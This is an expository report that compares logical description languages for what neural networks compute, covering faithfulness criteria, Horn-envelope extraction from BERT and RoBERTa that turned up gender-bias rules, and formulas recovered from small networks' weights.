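# Which logical languages can faithfully describe what neural networks compute

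## Five languages and what faithful description means

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the form of the function and the training procedure, and training sets the parameters, so nobody writes down the steps that the network carries out. Anyone with access can inspect the parameters, but a list of several billion numbers explains almost nothing. For more than thirty years researchers have therefore tried to restate what trained networks compute in notations that people can reason about, such as if-then rules, logical formulas, simple automata and short programs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks' internal workings), connects today's work with papers from 1992 and 1996 that extracted finite automata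 from recurrent networks. Recurrent networks are an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time.

A restricted formal notation of this kind is called a description language. None has become standard, partly because each can express some functions briefly, others only at enormous length, and others not at all. The choice also depends on what a researcher requires of a faithful description, and the literature uses "faithful" for at least three different requirements. Most of the networks in question are transformers, so we describe their structure first.

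### Inside a transformer

Transformers are the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and almost every other large language model. A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this starting vector as the sum of an embedding for the token and an encoding of its position, so "dog" in third place has a different starting vector from "dog" in ninth.

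From there on every position has its own vector, and each layer of the network adds to it twice:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running total at each position is the residual stream. Since every step is an addition, the vector after the last layer equals the starting vector plus everything the layers contributed on the way. That makes it possible to ask what any one component contributed. (These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the bookkeeping.)

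Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. A layer has several attention heads. Each head computes a query from the vector at position *i*, and a key and a value from the vector at every position *j*, all by multiplying with learned matrices. The score sᵢⱼ is the product of query and key, divided by a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

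The weights are positive and add up to one, so the head computes a weighted average of the values. If three positions have scores 0, 0 and ln 2, the exponentials are 1, 1 and 2, and the weights are ¼, ¼ and ½. If their values are 4, 8 and 10, the weighted average is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. The result is a plain average when all the scores are equal, and it is very close to a single position's value when that position's score is far above the others. In models that generate text, each position can use values only from itself and earlier positions.

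The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (the classic choice replaces every negative number with zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score for each possible next token. If the task is a yes-or-no question about a string, the network instead outputs a single probability and accepts the string if it is at least one half. Current models use variants of both blocks but still add each block's output to the vector.

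A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. The best-known example, the induction circuit, consists of two attention heads. One records at each position which token came just before it. The other uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what followed it, so that after "A B … A" the network continues with "B". (Complexity theorists use "circuit" differently, for a diagram of logic gates, also called a Boolean circuit.) In a causal intervention, a researcher replaces or removes an internal value, such as the output of one head, while the network runs, and observes how the network's output changes.

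### The languages

A Horn clause is a rule with any number of conditions and at most one conclusion, such as "if it has feathers and it lays eggs, then it is a bird". The conclusion cannot contain an "or". No set of Horn clauses can capture "if it is a bird, then it flies or it swims", because any set that allows a bird that only flies and a bird that only swims also allows a bird that does neither.

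Full propositional logic removes that restriction and combines yes-or-no variables freely with "and", "or" and "not", as in "the alarm sounds if (smoke or heat) and not test mode". Every function of a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs has such a formula, because one can list each combination of inputs that should yield "yes" and join the list with "or". With 50 inputs there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, so this guarantee is of little practical use when the function has no shorter formula.

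First-order rules have variables that range over objects, as in "if *x* is a parent of *y* and *y* is a parent of *z*, then *x* is a grandparent of *z*". This rule covers a family of any size, whereas propositional logic would need a separate rule for every triple of people. If-then rules of this form, without negation, make up the language Datalog. For language models, the objects can be positions in the text. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses rules such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", which applies wherever the city and the verb appear in the sentence.

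A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. To accept exactly the strings that end in *a*, it needs two states, one for "the last symbol was *a*" and one for everything else.

Programs are the least restricted of the five. The most relevant here belong to RASP, a family of small languages whose operations mirror attention and MLP layers. In the dialect that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, define, a "select" operation scores pairs of positions and an "aggregate" operation takes the softmax-weighted average. Simplifying their notation a little, the line

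previous = aggregate(select(key position = query position − 1), token)

gives every position the token immediately to its left, which is the first half of the induction circuit.

Only some of these languages can be ranked from weak to strong. Horn clauses rank below propositional logic, since every Horn clause is a propositional formula. But a propositional formula has a fixed list of variables, so it covers inputs of only one length. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that Boolean circuits have the same limitation, so theorists have to work with a family of circuits, one for each length. A DFA can handle inputs of any length, and so, in principle, can a transformer.

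A DFA can read strings of any length, but its memory is bounded, so it can't keep an unbounded count. Six states are enough to check brackets nested up to four deep: one for each depth from zero to four, and one for failure. No finite number of states is enough for unlimited nesting. Among the *k* + 1 strings of 0, 1, 2, … up to *k* opening brackets, at least two must leave a machine with *k* states in the same state, and it then accepts both or rejects both whatever closing brackets follow. A propositional formula can express any function of strings of a single fixed length. A formula for length 50 can therefore check nesting, which in a balanced string of that length is at most 25 deep.

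What first-order logic can express depends on its vocabulary. If its formulas can compare positions only by order, every set of strings they define has a DFA that recognises it, but some DFAs have no equivalent formula. With enough arithmetic on positions, the formulas have the same power as AC⁰, the class of Boolean circuits of moderate size with a fixed number of layers and only "and", "or" and "not" gates. They can then define sets of strings that no DFA recognises, such as a block of *a*'s followed by an equally long block of *b*'s. What a program language can express similarly depends on its instruction set. Even when it can express a network's computation, the program may still be unreadable. Whole transformers can be translated exactly into logic and into RASP, but the RASP version grows exponentially with the size of the network.

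### Three meanings of "faithful"

The most common measure is behavioural agreement, the share of tested inputs on which the description and the network give the same output. Huang and colleagues call theirs match accuracy, and count an input as a match only if the simplified program makes the same prediction as the network at every position that matters for the task. They accept a program when at least 90 percent of inputs match. They call such a program "causally faithful" because they found it by cutting parts out of the network and watching the effect, but match accuracy itself measures only agreement on samples. How strong this evidence is depends on how well the sample covers the inputs one cares about. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of length 50 over two letters, so a sample of ten thousand random ones contains roughly one in a hundred billion and could easily miss a rare pattern on which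 the network misbehaves.

A rule is sound if, on every possible input, the network predicts everything the rule concludes. A rule set is complete if, on every possible input, it derives everything the network predicts. Suppose a network answers "bird" for anything with feathers or a beak. The single rule "feathers, therefore bird" is sound but not complete, because it misses a beaked animal without feathers. The rule "everything is a bird" is complete but not sound. A rule set with both properties computes exactly the network's function. Establishing either property takes a proof or an exhaustive search. Belle, Benedikt and colleagues (2025) noted in *Logic and Neural Networks*, a report on a research seminar, that existing verification methods did not scale to very deep networks.

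A description can match a network's output on every input without matching its inner steps. For example, two small programs each take two bits, *p* and *q*, and output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Program A computes "*p* or *q*" and "*p* and *q*", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Program B computes "*p* but not *q*" and "*q* but not *p*", then outputs 1 if either is true.

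| p | q | A: p or q | A: p and q | A: output | B: p, not q | B: q, not p | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An intervention can distinguish A from B, although no test of inputs and outputs can. We can run both programs on *p* = *q* = 1 and replace the second intermediate value with the one it has when *p* = *q* = 0. In program A, this changes "*p* and *q*" from 1 to 0, so the output changes from 0 to 1. In program B, the second intermediate value was already 0, so the output stays 0.

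A description is mechanistically faithful if its parts correspond to parts of the network, so that changing a part of the description predicts the effect of changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general theory of this correspondence. It defines an interchange intervention as overwriting a part's value with the value it takes on another input, and scores an algorithm by how often these interventions have the same effect on the algorithm as on the network.

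The difference matters in practice because two mechanisms that agree on familiar inputs can give different answers on new ones. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies language models trained to follow the order of three or five objects through up to a hundred successive rearrangements. The models learned one of two methods, and sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements into increasingly large groups, layer by layer. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible final orders, and then computed the rest. The paper distinguishes the two methods by patching internal values from one run into another and by training small classifiers to read the even-or-odd bit from the residual stream. Both kinds of model did well up to about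 the training length. Beyond it, models that used grouping alone were generally more accurate.

Even interventions can fail to single out one explanation, however. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons on the same two-bit function that programs A and B compute. They then enumerated its possible explanations and found 85 circuits that reproduced the function without error, each with an average of about 536 consistent readings in terms of logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found that both aligned perfectly with the network under interchange interventions. The number of valid explanations grew in larger networks and fell, up to a point, when one network was trained on several functions at once. These are toy networks, and nobody has shown whether the problem is as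 bad in a language model or goes away.

Part of the trouble is that researchers can choose which activations stand for which variable of the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping from activations to variables can be arbitrarily complicated. A claim of mechanistic faithfulness is therefore meaningful only if the mapping is restricted. Most researchers allow only linear mappings because they assume that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space.

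The scores can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. In 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well got the better score on a standard intervention-based measure.

A causal account is not always necessary. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that certain attention patterns correlated with models following a systematic rule on unfamiliar inputs, yet blocking those patterns could make a model follow the rule more closely. The patterns were useful for predicting the models' behaviour even though they were the wrong explanation for it.

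### Two kinds of question to put to a network

Extraction methods differ in which queries they use. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string, and running the network on that string gives the answer. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed description matches the network on every string, and the answer is yes or a counterexample. For example, if the proposed description is "accepts exactly the strings that end in *a*" and the network rejects *bba*, then *bba* is a counterexample. A learning procedure can use it to repair the description and then make another equivalence query.

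Many procedures with good theoretical guarantees need both kinds of query, but a trained network can directly answer only the first. Researchers usually replace the equivalence query with a search for disagreement among sampled inputs, which measures behavioural agreement but doesn't guarantee exact equality. Neither query examines the inner steps of the computation, so a procedure that uses only these queries would accept program A as a description of program B.

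### Two tasks and three scales

Languages as different as Horn clauses and RASP are easier to compare on the same problems. This report uses two, both about strings of *a*'s and *b*'s. Majority is the problem of deciding whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s, and parity is the problem of deciding whether its number of *a*'s is even. For *aabab*, which has three *a*'s and two *b*'s, the answer to majority is yes and the answer to parity is no. In both problems, the order of the letters doesn't matter, but any letter can affect the answer. Changing one letter always reverses the answer to parity, but it affects majority only when the count is close. The comparison covers both problems in each of the five languages, at one fixed length and at every length.

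A language's expressiveness is determined by which functions it can state and how long those statements have to be. Learnability concerns how many queries and how much computation it takes to find the right description of a given network. A short description may exist but be impractical to find. Checkability concerns whether someone who has a description can confirm that it is faithful in whichever of the three senses they claim.

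These scales trade off against one another, even when no network is involved. One example is the difficulty of checking whether two descriptions in the same language are equivalent. Fast procedures can do this for two DFAs or two sets of propositional Horn clauses. For two arbitrary propositional formulas, no known procedure is fast in every case, and finding one would prove that P = NP. For two programs in a general-purpose language, no procedure can always give the right answer.

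## Horn rules extracted from BERT and RoBERTa

Horn clauses are a narrow part of propositional logic, but they are unusually easy to learn. *Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses* (Angluin, Frazier and Pitt, 1992) gave an algorithm that finds any set of propositional Horn clauses exactly, using membership and equivalence queries. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to BERT and RoBERTa, two early families of transformers that fill in a missing word in a sentence. Those models are long out of date, but the study's main difficulty remains, because a trained network of any age has no particular reason to behave like a set of Horn clauses.

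### The 1992 algorithm

We can describe an input by the set of variables that are true in it. With four variables *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the set {a, c} stands for the input in which only *a* and *c* are true. An input breaks the rule "a and c → d" if it contains *a* and *c* but not *d*. If a rule's conclusion is "false", every input that meets the rule's conditions breaks it. A Horn theory is a set of Horn clauses, and it accepts the inputs that break none of them.

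If a Horn theory accepts two inputs, it also accepts their intersection, the set of variables true in both. Suppose the intersection meets all the conditions of some rule. Then both inputs meet them too, so both contain the rule's conclusion, and so does the intersection. (The conclusion can't be "false", since both inputs would then have broken the rule.)

Conversely, any collection of inputs closed under intersection is exactly the set that some Horn theory accepts. Suppose an input *x* is outside the collection. If no member contains *x*, the rule "all of *x* → false" excludes *x* but no member. Otherwise, the intersection of all members that contain *x* also contains *x* and is itself a member, so it must include some variable *q* that *x* lacks. The rule "all of *x* → *q*" then excludes *x* but no member. One such rule for each input outside the collection gives a Horn theory that accepts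 exactly the collection, though the theory is usually very long.

The algorithm relies on intersections throughout. It keeps a list of rejected inputs and a set of rules, both empty at first, and repeats four steps:

1. Make an equivalence query with the current rules, and stop if the answer is yes.
2. If the target accepts the counterexample, delete every rule that the counterexample breaks.
3. If the target rejects the counterexample, intersect it with each input on the list. Use membership queries to find the first intersection that is smaller than the listed input and that the target also rejects, and put it in that input's place. If there is none, add the counterexample to the end of the list.
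4. After any change to the list, rebuild the rules. Each listed input *x* yields one rule from all of *x* to each variable outside *x*, and one from all of *x* to "false".

In an example from Angluin and colleagues, the target consists of "a and c → d" and "a and b → c". The last two rows show the rules that remain after further counterexamples remove the wrong ones.

| Counterexample | Target | List of rejected inputs | Rules |
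|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | rejects | {a, b, c} | abc → d, abc → false |
| {a, b, c, d} | accepts | {a, b, c} | abc → d |
| {a, b, d} | rejects | {a, b} | ab → c, ab → d |
| {a, c} | rejects | {a, b}, {a, c} | ab → c, ab → d, ac → d |

In the third row, {a, b, d} and {a, b, c} intersect in {a, b}, which the target rejects, so {a, b} replaces the longer set in the list. In the fourth row, the intersection is {a}, which the target accepts, so {a, c} is added to the list. The final rules are equivalent to the target, though one of them, "ab → d", is redundant.

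Intersecting counterexamples removes irrelevant conditions from the rules. Without this step, the algorithm could add exponentially many rules even when the target is the single rule "a → false". Each counterexample might contain *a* and a different half of the other variables, and each would add its own overly specific rule.

An improved version of the algorithm needs on the order of *mn* equivalence queries and *m*²*n* membership queries to learn a target with *m* clauses over *n* variables. No algorithm restricted to one kind of query can learn every Horn theory in polynomial time. According to *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026), no efficient algorithm can reliably learn an approximately correct Horn theory from random examples alone unless NP = RP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

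### When no Horn theory fits

The inputs that a network accepts may not be closed under intersection, and when they aren't, the 1992 algorithm may run forever. Blum and colleagues demonstrate this with the target "(not *a*) and (*b* or *c*)", again over four variables. Suppose the first counterexample is {d}, which the target rejects. The algorithm adds rules from *d* to *a*, to *b*, to *c* and to "false". If the next counterexample is {b, d}, which the target accepts, the algorithm removes every rule except "d → b". It removes that rule too after the counterexample {c, d}, which the target also accepts. The rule set is then empty again, so the same three counterexamples can repeat indefinitely. Any Horn theory that accepts both {b, d} and {c, d} must also accept their intersection, {d}, which the target rejects.

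Blum and colleagues therefore aim for the target's Horn envelope, the strongest Horn theory that the target implies. Every formula has one, and it accepts every input the target accepts, plus all intersections of those inputs. Its rules are sound, meaning that every input the target accepts obeys them, but they may be incomplete, because the target can reject an input that obeys them all. The target in the example accepts six of the sixteen possible inputs, and closing these under intersection adds two more, {d} and the empty set. The resulting envelope consists of the single rule "a → false" and loses "b or c" entirely.

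To find an envelope, the adapted algorithm also keeps the accepted inputs it has met. For each rejected input *x* on its list, it intersects all the known accepted inputs that contain *x*:

- If there are none, it writes the rule "all of *x* → false".
- If the intersection is larger than *x*, it writes a rule from *x* to everything in the intersection.
- If the intersection is *x* itself, the accepted inputs prove that no sound Horn rule can exclude *x*. The algorithm then excludes it with the weakest clause available, which leads from *x* to "at least one of the variables outside *x*".

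In the example, {b, d} and {c, d} intersect in {d}, so the algorithm adds "d → a or b or c". This clause excludes only {d}, which breaks the loop. The algorithm uses such clauses only for this purpose and leaves them out of the final output.

The number of queries depends on *k*, the number of non-Horn examples, which are inputs that the target rejects but its envelope accepts. With *n* variables and an envelope of *e* rules, the algorithm makes at most (2*n* + 1)(*e* + *k*) equivalence queries and (*n* + 1)(*e* + *k*)² membership queries. For the small target above, with *n* = 4, *e* = 1 and *k* = 2, these limits are 27 and 45. If the target is Horn, *k* is zero and the bounds are of the same order as in 1992. But *k* can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so the guarantee is useful only for targets that are nearly Horn.

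A much better algorithm is unlikely, because a fast method for learning envelopes would also learn any formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses whose conclusions may contain "or". The proof adds a variable *v*′ for every variable *v* to stand for "not *v*". The clause "b or c" then becomes "b′ and c′ → false", which is Horn. For each pair, one more clause rules out *v* and *v*′ both being true, and another requires at least one of them to be true. Only this last clause is not Horn. The envelope drops it, but translating the envelope back still gives a formula equivalent to the original. An envelope learner could run on this encoded problem. If it queries a set with exactly one member of each pair, the answer comes from the original formula, and for any other set the answer is no. Learning CNF is notoriously hard, and Angluin and colleagues already cited cryptographic evidence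 that membership queries do little to help.

*Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2018) avoids this obstacle with a different kind of query, which checks whether a given rule holds for every accepted input. With such queries, its algorithm learns approximate envelopes in polynomial time. A human expert may be able to answer these queries, but answering them for a network requires searching all the inputs that meet the rule's conditions.

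### The experiment

Blum and colleagues tested BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large. Each model filled in the blank at the start of one template sentence: "… was born [year] in [continent] and is a [occupation]." Twenty-six yes-or-no variables encode each input: five for period of birth, nine for place, ten for occupation and two for gender. At most one variable in each group can be true. The researchers picked the ten occupations because a simpler probe had already found clear gender bias on them, so biased rules were expected.

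To answer a membership query, the model fills the blank in a sentence, and the answer is yes if its pronoun matches the gender in the input. In one of the simpler probes, about a male nurse born in Europe between 1892 and 1934, the model gave "she" a probability of 79 percent and "he" 7 percent. If no variable in a group is true, the sentence contains a phrase such as "an unknown place". The algorithm needs these phrases because it intersects inputs, and the intersection of a European nurse and an Asian nurse contains only "nurse".

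Random batches of inputs took the place of equivalence queries, so how much a passed check proves depends on the size of the batch. The researchers capped the number of these simulated queries at 50, 100 or 200 and ran the algorithm ten times per model at each cap. The average run took this many hours:

| Cap | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
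| 100 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 15.7 |

With a cap of 200, five rules turned up in all ten runs on all four models:

- nurse and male → false
- priest and female → false
- mathematician and female → false
- footballer and female → false
- banker and female → false

Blum and colleagues read the first rule as "nurses are women". This reading also requires the assumption that everyone is male or female, which they state and which is not a Horn clause.

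Some of the rules specific to one model are more surprising. All ten runs on BERT-large produced "lawyer and female → Australia", so the model writes "she" for a lawyer only if the sentence places her in Australia. For RoBERTa-large, seven of ten runs at the middle cap produced "singer and male → before 1875". The simpler probe measured an average bias score per occupation, which could not reveal interactions like these.

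These rules may not be sound, however. The algorithm begins with the strongest conclusion that fits the examples so far and weakens it only when it finds a counterexample. If every accepted female lawyer in the samples happens to be Australian, the algorithm keeps the rule about Australia. The study treats rules that recur in at least seven of ten runs as the most reliable. Recurrence rules out some coincidences, but ten runs that sample in the same way can all miss the same rare exception.

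Exhaustive checking would have settled the matter with 660 runs per model. The paper dismisses it as an exponential task, which is true in general, since 26 unrestricted variables have about 67 million combinations. Here, though, each attribute has at most one value, so even with "unknown" as an extra option there are only 6 × 10 × 11 × 3 = 1,980 possible inputs. Gender is not part of the sentence, so 660 sentences cover everything the template can express. Sixty of those are enough to decide whether "nurse and male → false" is sound. The complete table would also give the exact envelope and the value of *k*.

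Restricting inputs to valid ones also matters for any measure of behavioural agreement. Borchmann and colleagues warn that when a target accepts very few assignments, a theory that rejects everything can look like an excellent approximation. Here, that useless theory would be right on more than 99.99 percent of the 67 million combinations.

All of this evidence comes from the word the model puts in the blank, because the method never looks inside the network. A rule about nurses doesn't show which attention heads are responsible or what would happen if someone removed one. Ozaki, a co-author of the BERT study, writes in *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) that a formalism extracted from a black box can inform us about its overall behaviour but does not explain its internal behaviour.

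### Later extractions by query

The 2023 study had no probabilistic guarantee because it capped the number of equivalence queries. To provide one, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, studied the same four models but replaced Horn rules with decision trees, which classify an input through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. They chose sample sizes so that, with at least 90 percent probability, a tree with few enough errors on its sample would disagree with the model on at most 20 percent of inputs. The results confirmed the 2023 findings, with occupation as the most relevant feature and "nurse → female" as the most frequent rule.

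Their template allowed only 360 different sentences, and the largest samples contained 546, so labelling all 360 would again have taken less computation and left no error to bound. Labelling a sample took about 85 to 510 seconds on a laptop. At a similar speed, labelling the earlier study's 660 sentences would take perhaps ten minutes, compared with 12 to 16 hours for a single run at the highest cap.

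Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, moved on to richer rules and to models that answer questions. EL is a Horn-type logic for describing categories, with statements such as "conifers are gymnosperms that bear cones". They asked Mistral 7B, Mixtral 47B, Llama2 13B and Llama3 8B membership queries such as "Can algae be considered a subcategory of plant?", and tried to reconstruct ontologies (formal descriptions of a subject) written by human experts.

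Some models tended to answer "True" to any long question, so the researchers broke long questions into shorter ones. When the questions about cell types were in a formal notation, the answers from three of the four models produced an ontology that implied every candidate statement, although the original ontology implied only 16 percent of them. Questions in ordinary English worked better. On an ontology of animals, Mixtral reached an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 means that the result implies all the right statements and no wrong ones. Mistral had the best average over all the small ontologies and prompts, at 0.49. With a simulated teacher that always answered correctly, the same algorithm scored between 0.89 and 1, so most of the shortfall came from the models' answers.

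These scores measure how well the rules agree with a human-written ontology, not how faithfully they describe the network. The rules extracted from Mistral included "carnivores are mammals", which is wrong about animals but may describe Mistral accurately. The method also sometimes overrides the model. If a model affirms several statements but denies something that follows from them, the tool counts the consequence as true. This keeps the result logically consistent but misdescribes a model that is inconsistent.

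### Constraints and derivations

So far a Horn rule has been a constraint that accepted inputs must obey, but such constraints can miss everything about a language, as they do for majority. For strings of three letters, we use one variable per position, true if the letter is an *a*, and write each input as the set of positions where the variable is true. Majority accepts {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Intersecting the pairs gives {1}, {2} and {3}, and intersecting those gives the empty set. Closing the accepted inputs under intersection therefore produces all eight possible inputs, so the envelope contains no rules. This is also true for all longer strings. At length 50, the non-Horn examples are all the strings that majority rejects, which are more than half of about 10¹⁵.

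Parity does hardly better. At length three, its envelope has one rule, which excludes *aaa*. At length 50, it has fifty rules, each requiring one letter to be an *a* if the other 49 are. Together these rules exclude only fifty strings, while parity rejects half of all strings of that length.

For majority, it helps to describe the rejected strings instead. At length three, these strings have at most one *a* and are closed under intersection. The rule "1 and 2 → false" and the matching rules for the other two pairs of positions describe them exactly. Describing the rejected strings does not help with parity, because {1} and {2} both have an odd number of *a*'s but their intersection is empty. Adding a twin variable at every position for "this letter is a *b*" helps with both tasks, as the hardness proof implies. Horn constraints can then single out the accepted strings of any task at a fixed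 length, although parity at length 50 takes 2⁴⁹ rules.

Horn rules can also serve as instructions for deriving an output, starting from the true variables as facts. Forward chaining adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all present, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The answer is yes if "yes" is derived. Used this way, the rules "1 and 2 → yes", "1 and 3 → yes" and "2 and 3 → yes" compute majority at length three. Datalog rules also work this way.

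Adding facts never undoes a derivation, so forward chaining can compute only monotone functions, in which making more inputs true never turns a yes into a no. It can compute all of them, using one rule for each minimal set of facts that guarantees a yes. Parity is not monotone, because one more *a* can turn an even count into an odd one, so no set of rules can derive it from the *a*'s alone.

Negated inputs remove this limit. If the facts also include which letters are *b*'s, the rules can carry "even so far" or "odd so far" from each position to the next. Four rules per letter are enough, or 200 at length 50. These intermediate conclusions are helper variables, and they also reduce the number of rules needed for majority. At length 50, majority needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ rules without helpers, one for each set of 26 positions, but it can be done with fewer than 2,600 using helpers of the form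 "at least *j* of the first *i* letters are *a*'s". Each of these rule sets still covers only one input length.

Helper variables make a description harder to find, because a query sets only the network's inputs, so the learner has to invent the helpers. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* uses an earlier theorem to show that, under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict Horn formulas with helper variables, even approximately and with membership queries. Eliminating the helpers first does not always solve the problem, because translating a formula into plain Horn clauses can make it exponentially longer.

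## Boolean formulas and logic gates found inside networks

Researchers who can inspect a network's internals can look for its intermediate conclusions among its neurons and connections instead of guessing them from queries. Several groups have tried this with full propositional logic, giving up the Horn restriction that makes exact learning fast. They have matched one simple kind of network exactly and recovered the formulas behind some small trained networks, but their formulas fit language models much less closely.

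### Compiling a network exactly

The easiest case is a network whose neurons can output only 0 or 1. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. If the inputs are also 0 or 1, the neuron computes a Boolean function. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when

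1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

Either A or B is enough to reach the threshold when C is 0, but both are needed when C is 1. The neuron therefore computes "(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)", which is the majority of A, B and "not C".

If you write a formula for every neuron and connect the formulas in the same way as the neurons, you get a Boolean circuit for the whole network. The circuit matches the network on every input, and each block of gates corresponds to one neuron, so it is faithful in all three senses. But it can be as hard to reason about as the network, so Shi and colleagues compile it into a more restricted form, such as an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD). An OBDD is a flowchart that tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in yes or no.

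With such a diagram, a computer can quickly find the smallest number of input bits that must be flipped to change a given decision. No known method can do this quickly for every formula. Shi and colleagues used such diagrams to compare two networks trained on the same handwritten digits. Both were very accurate, but they differed widely in how many flips it took to change their decisions.

In the worst case, the compiled diagram for a single neuron with *n* inputs has on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. If the weights are integers, about *nW* nodes are enough, where *W* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Rounding real weights to a fixed precision makes this bound apply, and it raised the practical limit from dozens of input features to hundreds. The compiled diagram is then exact for the rounded network. This method can't handle transformers because their neurons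 output continuous values.

### A formula visible in the weights

For ordinary neurons, a Boolean formula can only approximate the computation. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks of this kind on Boolean formulas and then looked for the formulas in the weights. One network had 16 yes-or-no inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. Its target was in disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of "and" terms joined by "or":

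(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or (x₂ and x₆) or …

Each variable appeared in exactly one of the eight terms. The training data consisted of 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six true variables.

Adler and colleagues explain what the network learned with a theory they call feature channel coding. A neuron can compute the "and" of two inputs by adding them, subtracting a constant and replacing a negative result with zero. With a constant of 1, the result for x₃ and x₁₁ is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. According to the theory, a network repeats this computation on a set of neurons, which is the code for the term "x₃ and x₁₁", and both variables have positive weights to every neuron in that set.

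The raw table of weights, with one column per input and one row per hidden neuron, looks random. The pattern emerges if we put the columns of paired variables side by side and keep only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. The two columns of each pair are then almost identical, and their positive entries give the codes. Three of them are:

| Term | Hidden neurons in its code |
|---|---|
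| x₃ and x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ and x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ and x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

All three terms use neuron 6. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, are a major obstacle to interpreting networks one neuron at a time. Neuron 4 responds to four different terms, including "x₃ and x₁₁" and "x₀ and x₄". If only x₃ and x₄ are true, it responds much as it would if one of those terms were true, although the formula is false.

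The network still gets the answer right. The codes of the false pair, x₃ and x₄, share only neurons 0 and 4, while those of the true pair, x₃ and x₁₁, share six neurons, so the false pair produces a weaker signal. Neurons with a negative weight to the output weaken it further. Neuron 3, for instance, has positive weights from both x₃ and x₄, so it fires and lowers the output. Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so it lowers the output much less for the true pair.

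The network had 16 neurons and eight terms, so each term could have had its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training rarely finds this solution because many more solutions use overlapping codes, but they have not proved this.

The procedure for recovering a formula took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each variable with the one whose column was most strongly correlated with its own. In tests on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and training-set size, it almost always found every pair when the network had enough data to learn its task well. The procedure assumed that the formula consisted of separate pairs, which made the task easier. It also couldn't distinguish "and" from "or", because that difference lies in the constants, which it didn't use. Among neurons with a positive weight to the output, the average constant was −0.61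 in networks trained on "and" pairs and 0.008 in networks trained on a single long "or".

The score for this procedure compares the recovered formula with the one that generated the training data, so it doesn't directly measure agreement with the network. The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs. With 16 variables, only 14,876 of the 65,536 possible inputs have two to six true variables. Running the network on all 65,536 inputs would take very little time and would show whether the formula is sound and complete.

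The weights can also show which of several equivalent formulas a network uses. Adler and colleagues trained a network on a CNF formula, "(x₃ or x₁₁) and (x₉ or x₁₂) and …". Most of the hidden neurons detected pairs in which both variables were false, and had negative weights to the output, whereas the researchers had expected them to compute the "or" clauses. The network was computing "not ((not x₃ and not x₁₁) or …)", which is true for exactly the same inputs as the original formula, so the researchers could not have distinguished the two by querying the network.

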